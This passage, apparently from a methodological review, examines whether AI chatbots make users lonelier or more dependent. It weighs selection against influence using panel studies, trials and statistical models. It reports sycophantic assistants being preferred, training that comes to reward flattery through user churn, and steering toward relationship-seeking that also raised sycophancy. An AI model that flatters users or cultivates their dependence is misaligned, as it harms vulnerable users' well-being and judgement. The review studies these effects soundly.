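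The correction for dropout relies heavily on the number of past Prolific tasks, which should affect who returns but be otherwise unrelated to later well-being. That assumption is debatable, because people who answer many surveys may also lack company. The correction made little difference in the well-being equations. For interaction intensity, the correction term λ had a coefficient of 0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.09). Dropout bias is also less of a concern because almost 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, which accounts for most of the dropout and may have had little to do with chatbots.

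The table below gives the main results in standard deviations (SD). The estimates in the last two columns also adjust for baseline well-being, age, gender, relationship status and time on the service.

| Kind of engagement | Baseline engagement and later engagement | Later engagement and later well-being | Baseline engagement and later well-being, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) |
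| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
| Companionship, from their stated reason for use | 0.23 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |

People who were heavily engaged at baseline tended to be heavily engaged a year later, when heavy engagement was linked to slightly lower well-being. Baseline engagement had no clear direct link with later well-being once the statistical model included later engagement.

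This does not establish that early use was harmless, because controlling for later engagement removes any effect that early use had by making people heavier users later. For intensity, that indirect effect is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. Adding the direct effect of −0.03 gives a total of about −0.06 SD in well-being for each extra SD of baseline intensity, which is small.

But the indirect path isn't evidence of harm either, because the researchers measured later engagement and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost a job halfway through the year might have become unhappy and then turned to chatbots for company. Adjusting for baseline well-being doesn't correct for this, since the unhappiness began after the baseline.

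Zhang and colleagues tested whether the timing of engagement mattered by replacing the later measurement with simulated values for some point during the year. They made these values by mixing each person's two real measurements and adding noise. The link with well-being remained negative but weakened as the mix moved towards the baseline measurement. This would happen if recent use reduced well-being, but also if unhappiness drove recent use. The simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it contains no new information about what people did between the surveys.

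How the study counted people who had quit matters less. It recorded the 108 people who no longer used the chatbots as having zero engagement, so if people tended to quit when their lives improved, this group alone could have produced the negative link. Without them, the link between later intensity and later well-being was, if anything, stronger, at −0.12.

The paper's explanation for the lower well-being is that chatbots displace human company. More intensive users reported spending less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time this way had lower well-being. According to the abstract, this mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being, but the estimates don't support "mainly". About −0.02 of the association between intensity and well-being runs through time in person, and −0.06 does not. The −0.06 is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but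 it is still the larger part. The researchers also measured time in person only in the second survey, so people who lost touch with friends for some other reason and then turned to chatbots would produce the same result.

Among the 331 people who kept using the chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The same people answered both times, so a change in respondents cannot explain the rise. It could still reflect selection, because people who found no companionship in the chatbots may have been more likely to quit. Zhang and colleagues also had no access to records of Character.AI's changes to its models, so they could not connect any shift in users to a shift in the chatbots' behaviour.

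### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

With only two surveys, Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether use or unhappiness came first. A panel with more surveys has a better chance. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey they reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Only 26% to 30% had done so at any one time, so the study followed ordinary adults and included few extreme users like those OpenAI had followed.

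The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, four months later. So did people who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection.

In the other direction, greater chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation four months later but did not significantly predict lower social connection. Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, while feelings of isolation change more easily. This is reasonable and fits what is known about loneliness scales whose scores change slowly.

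Measurement error could explain the apparent effect of chatbot use on later emotional isolation. The researchers measured isolation with a single question, and one noisy answer captures only part of how lonely someone already was. If lonelier people use chatbots more, the part it misses could make use look like a cause of later isolation. A broader, more reliable measure reduces this problem, and with that measure the apparent effect was not significant. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

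Folk and Dunn asked their panel about major life events, such as moving home, a breakup or becoming a parent, which OpenAI's data did not cover. Hedrih reports that these events did not predict more chatbot use later. Breakups were followed by a fall in social connection, but not by more chatbot use. This makes sudden upheavals a less likely explanation for the link between use and isolation, but it doesn't rule out slower changes, such as a friendship that fades over a year or a depression that gradually gets worse.

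An experiment can test part of the claim. In one described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and others randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is some evidence that the chatbot was a poor remedy for loneliness, but not that it made anyone lonelier.

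### Choosing whom and what to test

Conversation records are most useful for finding people who would be rare in an ordinary trial. If 1 user in 100 is becoming more dependent, a trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users will contain about ten such people. Even if each worsened by 0.5 SD, the average would move by only 0.005 SD. A company could instead search its records for users who show growing signs of dependence and invite them to take part. Phang and colleagues think users should opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, so the volunteers might differ from those who ignored the invitation. The company would still have to assign the volunteers to groups at random, because users selected for a rising trend will tend to show a smaller rise later even without any intervention (regression to the mean).

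Estimating how rare the pattern is requires a random sample of users, since the heaviest 1,000 on a given day are by definition unusual. The share of messages on a topic is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how many people sent them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection. Millions of people might each send a few such messages, or a small group might send most of them. The concentration among OpenAI's power users makes the small group more plausible. Even a small fraction of users can be many people, since ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's study, and 1 in 1,000 of them would be 400,000 people.

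The timing of a change in users' behavior can help a company decide whether to investigate it with an experiment. Divorces and bereavements happen to different users at different times, while a new model version can reach most users within days. If thousands of users whose conversations had been steady for months began seeking more support in the week after a release, the company would have good reason to randomly assign users to the old or new version. A rise spread evenly over the year is harder to interpret, since it could come from a slow effect of the assistant or from unrelated events in users' lives.

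## Telling influence apart from users choosing what suits them

Selection alone can produce the pattern that people would expect from an assistant that makes its users dependent. Suppose a company offers a warm model and a cool one. Half of its users score 4 on a dependence scale, half score 2, and nobody's score ever changes. High scorers choose the warm model with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.2. The average scores are then:

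warm model: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

cool model: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4

Now suppose users gradually find out which model they like, and the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. The averages become 3.8 and 2.2, and the gap grows from 1.2 points to 1.6. A researcher who surveyed both groups twice would see average dependence rise among the warm model's users and fall among the cool model's users, even though the only change was that one user in ten switched models.

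When the two models have equally many users, as here, the gap follows a simple rule:

gap = difference between the two kinds of user × difference in their probability of choosing the warm model

Tracking the same people over time shows when users have only chosen the model that suits them. In that case, each person's second score equals their first, so the average change is zero for both models and for the people who switched between them.

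That check fails if people's scores are already changing when they choose a model. Suppose some users of the cool model are slowly losing touch with their friends. Their loneliness rises by 0.25 points a month whichever model they use, from 2.0 in January to 3.0 in May, and they switch to the warm model at the end of February. Everyone else stays with the cool model and stays at 2.0. The switchers' average rises by 0.625 points, from 2.125 before the switch to 2.75 after it, while the others' average does not change. The check would attribute that rise to the warm model, even though the warm model had no effect on anyone.

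Monthly surveys would reveal this, because the switchers' loneliness was already rising between January and February, but surveys in only January and May would miss it. If Dana's marriage ends on a Friday and she switches that weekend, earlier surveys won't show a warning trend, however many there are.

The error can also make the warm model look better than it is. If people switch to it when they feel worst, many will soon feel better anyway. Economists expect a similar dip in earnings just before people enrol in job training. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) note in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* that estimates of the training's effect depend heavily on how researchers handle this dip.

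### Which model, how much, and whether to stay

Users choose which model to talk to, which distorts comparisons between models. They also choose how much to use it, which distorts comparisons between heavy and light users, and whether to keep using it, which distorts comparisons of one product's users over time. A study can remove one of these distortions and still have the other two. For example, a trial that assigns models at random may still let people decide how long to talk.

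*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which model users choose. In the last of its five studies, 500 Americans each described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. They discussed it for three turns each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, labelled only A, B and C, then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order in which people met the assistants nor the topic made a discernible difference.

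People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it had given the most objective advice.

Three turns capture only a first impression, and people may later tire of flattery or grow fond of a challenging assistant. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language from the neutral one. The alternatives to the sycophantic assistant were therefore drier than most ordinary products, and the preference for sycophancy over a normal default might be weaker. Still, the result counts against the idea that people will avoid sycophancy if a company lets them pick a style.

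Self-selection can look like influence only if users' choice of assistant varies with the trait being studied. If dependent and independent users all chose the sycophantic assistant with probability 0.546, its users would be no more dependent on average than users of other assistants. The reasons people gave make such variation plausible, since someone who rarely feels understood at home may value an assistant that seems to understand. A researcher could check this by measuring loneliness before offering the choice.

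What people want from a chatbot also seems to affect how much they use it. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year. At the end, those who had come mainly for companionship were using the chatbots about 0.40 standard deviations more intensively than others who had started at the same intensity. People who shared more about themselves at the start showed no such difference.

Intensity at the start in turn predicted who was still using the chatbots a year later, with each extra standard deviation multiplying the odds by 1.95 (95% interval 1.45 to 2.64). About 75% of those who answered the second survey were still users, so one extra standard deviation would raise a typical person's chance of still being a user to about 86%.

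An assistant's influence can also lead users to choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to an assistant for three weeks, those with the sycophantic one ended up nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Using an assistant can therefore partly create the preference for it. Dana might first pick a model because it seems to understand her, then find her sister harder to talk to by comparison, and so pick the model again more readily. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social contacts start using companions intensely and then see even less of other people.

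With such a loop, there may be no correct way to divide the gap between two models into a percentage due to selection and a percentage due to influence, because the earlier influence caused some of the later sorting. A clearer question is what would happen to Dana if the company changed only the assistant's behaviour.

Training can also exploit selection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes in a system's data caused by its own behaviour, including changes in who its users are. Suppose half of an assistant's users give a thumbs-up to 6% of flattering replies and the other half to 2%, for an average of 4%. If the second half leave in irritation, the average rises to 6%, though nobody who stayed has changed. A developer who retrains on the remaining users' ratings would then reward flattery more strongly. The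 assistant would have learned a behaviour that raises reward, but it would not yet have influenced users in the sense used here.

### The same problem with habits and friends

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes true state dependence, where being unemployed itself changes a person's later chances of unemployment, from spurious state dependence, where people's chances differed all along and past unemployment is only a sign of that difference.

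Heckman illustrates this with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws one ball per period, and a red ball means that the event happens. For Dana, red could mean that she asks the assistant instead of deciding alone. If people have urns with different mixtures and put every ball back, those who drew red last time are more likely to draw red again, although no urn changes. If everyone starts with the same urn but each red draw adds more red balls, past draws again predict future ones, but because of habit. Heckman also considers urns in which some balls are replaced at random over time, whatever people draw. Past draws then help predict the next few draws but are little help with distant ones, much as a bad year might explain Dana's use in both March and April.

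In some urn models, habit and fixed differences between people are impossible to tell apart by observation alone. Suppose each person's urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The chance of red after one red draw is 2/3. It is also 2/3 if each person's urn never changes and the shares of red are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. Every possible sequence of draws has the same probability in one arrangement as in the other, so no record of who asked the assistant when, however long, could show whether asking was habit-forming. A researcher would have to intervene, for instance by making some people ask and seeing whether they ask more often afterwards. Heckman's habit urn is easier to recognise because only red draws add balls, so a person's rate of red draws climbs with experience.

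Heckman found signs of both processes in data on married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before raised the chance of working now, even after he allowed broadly for differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated this effect. Chatbot use is unlikely to be much simpler.

Sociologists face a version of this problem because people choose their friends. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him. They may instead have become friends because they both love roller-coasters, and the same thrill-seeking may have led each of them to jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them.

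Their main result is that if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they later do, observation alone cannot isolate the friend's influence without strong further assumptions. Neither controlling for each person's past behaviour nor assuming linear relationships between the variables solves this. The same problem arises when users choose an assistant, because their choice reflects traits that no survey has recorded.

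According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers could still estimate influence if they measured either every part of the hidden trait that affects the outcome or every part that affects the choice of friend. The second looks more achievable for a company. It may never learn everything that makes people lonely, but it could ask users why they are picking the warm model when they pick it, and compare people who gave similar reasons.

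Another idea, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, is to find someone who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but cannot have influenced him. Any apparent influence from that person measures the bias. For assistants, people on a waiting list for the warm model could serve this purpose. If they are already becoming lonelier before they get the model, it cannot be the cause.

Shared surroundings are a separate difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats them, along with the similarity of friends, as nearly universal in studies of social influence. Users of one assistant may share an employer or a country, and a round of layoffs could lower all their moods at once. Companies have an advantage over sociologists because they can change the assistant overnight, while sociologists can't easily change the friends whose influence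 they study.

### What the statistical repairs assume

Without random assignment, researchers have to rely on assumptions about why people chose as they did. One common repair gives more weight to people who made unexpected choices. In the opening example, a high scorer had a 0.8 chance of choosing the warm model, so each one who did gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A low scorer who chose it gets 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted average for the warm model is then:

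(0.8 × 1.25 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 × 2) / (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5) = 3

The cool model's weighted average is also 3, so the false gap disappears. This works because only dependence affected the choice and the researcher had measured it perfectly. When the reasons for choosing change over time, Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, recommend a related method, the marginal structural model. The researcher recalculates the probabilities at every survey to account for how February's loneliness can affect March's choice, but anything unmeasured still causes bias.

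Eckles and Bakshy tested how well such adjustments work by comparing them with a large Facebook experiment that hid friends' posts of particular links from randomly chosen users. Seeing a friend share a link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it themselves. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and compared people who had seen a link with people who had not, the figure rose to 28.5 times, because friends tend to like the same things.

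Adjusting for age and gender barely helped, leaving the estimate more than three times too high. Also adjusting for how often someone had recently shared links from the same website lowered it to 8.9. Adjusting for more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour and other characteristics lowered it to 7.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

This suggests that studies of assistants should adjust for how often people sought emotional support from a chatbot before the warm model existed, and that adjusting for demographics will probably help little. Adjustment may work less well for assistants than it did for link sharing. Eckles and Bakshy warn about new behaviours, for which people have no history, and relying on an AI for company is new for many of its users. Sharing a link is also a single recorded act, while dependence builds slowly and surveys measure it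 poorly. People's past behaviour may already reflect the influence of an earlier version of the assistant.

**Individual fixed effects** give every person a separate starting level, so that the analysis compares Dana only with herself:

score of person i in month t = person i's usual level + effect of month t + β × (1 if using the warm model, otherwise 0) + noise

The estimate of β comes from people who switch. Each person's constant traits do not bias it if their effects are also constant, even if nobody measured them, which is an advantage over adjusting for a list of traits. Imai and Kim (2019), in *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, show that this advantage requires assuming that past outcomes do not affect present exposure and that past exposure does not directly affect present outcomes.

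Both assumptions are doubtful for assistants. The users who switched because they were growing lonelier violate the assumption about past outcomes, and fixed effects would show a harm that does not exist. Lasting influence violates the other assumption and can cause the method to miss a real harm. Suppose each month with the warm model permanently adds 0.2 points to Dana's dependence, and she uses it only in February and March. Her monthly scores from January to May are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.4. She averages 2.30 in the months with the model and 2.27 in the months without it, so the estimated effect is 0.03 points, although the model has raised her score by 0.4.

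**Cross-lagged models** ask whether use at one survey predicts loneliness at the next, after taking account of loneliness at the first, and also whether loneliness predicts later use. They seem well suited to finding out which came first. The trouble is that stable differences between people can produce such predictions without either variable affecting the other. In a two-survey model with standardized scores, the apparent effect of earlier use is:

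(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between earlier use and later loneliness, r₂ the correlation between loneliness scores in the two surveys, and r₃ the correlation between use and loneliness in the first survey. Suppose stable traits account for 70% of the variation in each measure, the two traits correlate at 0.5, and the rest is independent noise. Then r₂ is 0.7 and both r₁ and r₃ are 0.35, which gives an apparent effect of 0.12 SD even though the true effect is zero. In a panel of 1,000 people, that would be about five times its standard error. Chatbot use is a proxy for the loneliness that a noisy score misses, as with the single question about emotional isolation in Folk and Dunn's panel.

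Lucas (2023) reports in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* that, in simulations, the standard model is very likely to find false effects under realistic conditions and can also understate true ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* demonstrates the problem with real data by applying the model to randomly selected pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study.

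The usual alternative adds a random intercept, which separates each person's long-run level from the ups and downs around it. This needs at least three surveys, so it would work for Folk and Dunn's four but not for the Character.AI panel's two. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that a random intercept also cannot deal with causes that change over time.

Researchers disagree about whether the random intercept cross-lagged panel model should become the default. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, opposes its routine use. One drawback for studying assistants is that the model treats any lasting influence from before the first survey as part of a person's long-run level, which leaves that influence out of the estimate.

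**Instruments** avoid modelling people's reasons for choosing. An instrument is something that changes which assistant people use, has nothing to do with what those people are like, and affects the outcome only through that use. Suppose a company picks half of its new users at random and preselects the warm model for them. Everyone may change the setting. If 60% of this half end up with the warm model, against 40% of the others, and their average dependence is 0.04 points higher, the estimate is:

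effect = difference in outcome / difference in use = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 points

This is a complier effect, meaning it applies to people who used the warm model because the company preselected it. It does not cover people who would have sought it out anyway, and they may be the most vulnerable.

Accidents such as outages are less trustworthy instruments than a deliberate lottery. An outage reduces how much people use an assistant, but it may also annoy them or disrupt their work, and the estimated effect of using the assistant less would include those effects too. Weak instruments, which barely change what people use, also give unreliable estimates. If the preselected setting changed what only 2% of people used, a stray difference of 0.01 points between the groups would produce a false effect of 0.5 points.

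### Where the two explanations predict different things

Some observations can be evidence for or against influence without a full statistical model. The table compares what to expect if the assistant changes its users with what to expect if users only choose what suits them.

| What to look at | If the assistant influences users | If users only choose what suits them | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
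| Timing against a model change | People who use the assistant before and after the change begin to shift after it | The mix of users shifts as people join and leave, but individuals stay the same | A news event or a new feature may arrive in the same week, and slow influence may show no clear start |
| People who did not choose the model, such as staff whose employer switched | They shift too | They do not shift | They may barely use it, and those who dislike it most may find a way round it |
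| Direction of change | Each user moves further toward a prior view (sycophancy), or all move toward a common point (a model with its own slant) | Nobody moves, but users of different models become less alike | Regression to the mean looks like movement toward a common point, and people near the end of a scale have no room to move |
| Assigned dose compared with chosen dose | Outcomes change with the dose that researchers assign | Outcomes vary only with the dose that people choose | A trial may be too short, or may recruit people who would never have chosen a high dose |
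| After use stops | The shift lasts or fades, depending on what changed | Stopping makes no difference | A lasting effect looks like a trait that was always there, and people may stop because their lives have changed |
| After the company restores the old version | Reversible effects fade among people who stay | People whom the new version attracted leave, and individuals stay the same | Lasting effects do not reverse, and users may be upset at losing a version they liked |

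The direction in which users' answers shift is more useful for identifying the kind of influence than for showing that there is any. An assistant with moderate political views could pull people's answers toward the middle, but regression to the mean would do the same. Movement away from the middle is harder to explain as noise, but researchers would still need a comparison group, since friends and news sources also tend to reinforce the views people already hold.

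Research on the companion app Replika shows how much findings may depend on whether people choose to use the app or are assigned to it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) estimates the app's effects from social media posts. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the study compared the language of nearly 2,000 active Reddit users in the year before they first mentioned using Replika and the year after, with similar users as a comparison group. Afterwards, the Replika users' posts focused more on their relationships and contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) instead randomly assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or word games, and found no overall effect on their social health.

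These results would be consistent if people turn to Replika when their lives are already getting worse, as with the switchers whose friends were drifting away. Matching on earlier posts would miss a decline that had only just begun. But harm might also take longer than three weeks to appear, or occur mainly among people who seek out an AI companion. Someone's first public mention of Replika is also a poor guide to when they started using it, so the year before that mention may include some use. The trial is better evidence of how a few weeks of Replika affects an average volunteer, but it does not settle the effect on committed users.

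Assigning several strengths of a behaviour gives more information than comparing use with no use. Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of their model's relationship-seeking behaviour in steps and assigned the steps at random. They fitted nonlinear curves, which matters because people may like a little warmth but be put off by a lot. If users' responses vary with the assigned strength, the cause cannot be users picking the warmth they like. The responses could still depend partly on users' choices if people who enjoy a warmer model also say more to it.

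A signature that seems to prove influence can appear without it, for reasons that are hard to foresee. Some researchers had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while similarity would work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which friends resembled each other but did not influence each other. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated effect was still stronger from the named friend to the person naming them, which supporters of the test would have taken as a sign of influence. This happened because people tended to name friends with more typical traits, and those traits had their own effect on how people changed. Before relying on any signature in the table, a company could run a similar simulation, with realistic sorting and no influence, and count how often the signature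 appears.

Researchers can also measure selection directly by randomizing who gets a choice. In what Eckles and Bakshy call a doubly randomized preference trial, researchers randomly decide who may choose a model, then randomly assign models to everyone else. Suppose the warm model in the opening example raises every user's dependence by 0.2 points. The gap between the models would then be 0.2 points among people who were assigned one and 1.4 points among people who chose. Selection would account for the difference of 1.2 points.

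The trials of this kind that Eckles and Bakshy review had only 445 and 202 participants, mostly students choosing between mathematics and vocabulary exercises. They were too small to show whether choice had caused any bias. A trial on an assistant with millions of users could be large enough to show this.

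## Assigning people at random to different assistants

Randomly assigning people to assistants prevents them from choosing the one that suits them. Four trials in 2025 and 2026 did this with assistants that differed in how warm they were, how readily they agreed, whether they spoke aloud or what they knew about the user. The trials are good evidence that an assistant's manner can change what people want and believe, though the changes were mostly small. Participants still chose some things, especially how long to talk, and the best-known finding from these trials depends on that choice.

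### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The trial by Fang and colleagues combined three versions of ChatGPT, all running on GPT-4o, with three kinds of task to make nine groups. A third of the participants typed to ordinary ChatGPT, another third used a voice mode instructed to be professional and reserved, and the rest used a voice mode instructed to be emotionally engaging in both words and intonation. With each version, a third of the people could talk about anything, a third received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

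Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits remained in the analysis. Losing this many people can undo the benefits of random assignment if the groups lose different kinds of people. The nine groups ended with about 109 people on average and none had fewer than 99, so no version of the assistant seems to have caused many more people to leave than the others. The groups could still differ in the kinds of people who stayed.

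Every group used a chatbot. By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less than at the start, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The results can therefore be used to compare kinds of chatbot, but they can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks is better or worse than not using it.

The published results of the comparison have changed, and the later version is the one to go by. The March 2025 version reported that people assigned to either voice mode ended up less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. It also found that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and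 colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, even though the conversations differed between the groups.

The March effects were fragile in any case. The larger of the two effects of voice on loneliness was 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is about 0.05 SD, or a third of the change produced by moving one answer by one step. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, which leaves an unexplained spread of roughly 0.37 points between people. With about 327 people in each mode, the standard error of a difference between two modes should be about:

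0.37 × √(2 / 327) = 0.029 points

An effect of 0.04 is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in six. The March version gave a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, but an effect of 0.04 would need about four times as many people to reach that. This calculation is rough and assumes that the reported effect is in points of the scale, but it fits the later null result much better than the earlier positive one.

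Both versions report that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and showed more problematic use. The researchers set only a minimum time, which some participants didn't meet, and daily averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, with a mean of 5.32. Because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, this part of the trial is observational, with all the weaknesses of that kind of study. OpenAI's own summary describes the link between extended use and worse outcomes as correlational, not causal.

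Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but, as in the Character.AI panel, this doesn't account for people whose lives got worse after the first survey and who talked more as a result. The late baseline is a further problem for dependence and problematic use. A trial could settle the question by also randomly assigning how long people talk, for instance by capping some accounts at five minutes a day and asking other people to talk for twenty.

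### Why adjusting for minutes can mislead

People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. The March version adjusted for minutes to compare people who talked for equally long. But the assigned mode had itself changed how long people talked, so those with equal minutes in different groups were no longer the same kind of people.

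Suppose half of the participants in both the text and voice groups are having a bad month, and their loneliness rises by 0.2 points whichever chatbot they use. The other participants' loneliness doesn't change. People having a bad month talk for 5 minutes a day by text or 7 by voice, while the others talk for 3 by text or 5 by voice. Loneliness rises by an average of 0.1 points in each group, so comparing the full groups correctly shows that the mode makes no difference. But if we compare only people who talked for 5 minutes a day, all the text users are having a bad month and none of the voice users are. Voice then appears to have prevented a 0.2-point rise in loneliness, although it had no effect.

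In an ordinary linear analysis, adjustment changes the result by a simple rule:

adjusted difference = plain difference − (change in outcome per minute × difference in minutes)

In the example, this gives 0 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.2. In the March version, longer use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and the voice groups talked for longer. The adjustment must therefore have made voice look better than in the plain comparison. Some, and perhaps all, of the reported benefit came from this adjustment.

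Adjusting for minutes can also hide a real harm. An engaging voice might make people lonelier by keeping them talking when they would otherwise have called a friend. An analysis that holds minutes fixed would leave out that part of the voice's effect, but a company deciding whether to release the voice needs to know the whole effect.

The March version also reported that the advantages of voice faded among people who talked longest, and that for them the neutral voice looked worse than text for socialising and problematic use. This comparison has the same weakness, because someone who types to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day may be very different from someone who speaks to one for 15 minutes.

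The safest analysis compares everyone assigned to one mode with everyone assigned to another, however long they talked. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between the groups as randomly assigned. The assigned mode changed daily use by up to 1.81 minutes, but using it as an instrument to estimate the effect of time spent talking would be valid only if mode affected people solely through that time. An emotionally engaging voice could affect them in other ways.

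Even the intention-to-treat effect needs some care here, because the engaging voice differed from text in both its medium and its instructions about personality. A difference in outcomes between those two groups could come from either, but a difference between the two voice groups would point to the instructions.

### Warmth as a dose

Kirk and colleagues varied the relationship-seeking of Llama-3.1-70B in steps. Meta, the model's developer, lets others download and modify it. In their study, relationship-seeking covers humour, expressions of feeling, claims of lived experience, and replies that disclose more over time and signal investment in the relationship.

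Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which passes through a series of layers that revise it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, and becomes warmer at positive values and colder at negative ones. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

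To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only v. In essence, the training tried to make this quantity large:

d × (rise in log-probability of the warm reply − rise in log-probability of the cold reply)

Training sets d to +1 or −1 at random, adding v to the activations when d is +1 and subtracting it when d is −1. The same vector therefore has to make warm replies more likely in one direction and cold replies more likely in the other, so a single number, the strength λ, can move the model between them. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent as before.

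Steering gave Kirk and colleagues better control over the dose than the simpler method of instructing the model to be warm, as developers do in standing instructions. When they compared the two methods on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, one unit of λ moved the steered model by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.83 and GPT-4o by only 0.78.

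Users can also easily undo instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to "act more like a tool". Models following written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the scale, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. If participants in a trial could talk a cold assistant into being warm, those who craved warmth would get it whatever group they were in, and the selection bias that random assignment is meant to remove would return.

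The resistance test used strengths of ±1.5, outside the range used in the trial, so the vector may have protected the milder versions less well. The unsteered model had no such protection, which is one reason the main results leave out λ = 0 and compare the two warm strengths with the two cold ones. A gap between warm and cold could therefore mean that warmth draws people in, that coldness puts them off, or both.

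The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants with a warm assistant probably also had a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### What four weeks of warmth changed

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people, whose weekday conversations lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the main trial or the single session, so comparisons within each group are much safer than comparisons between them.

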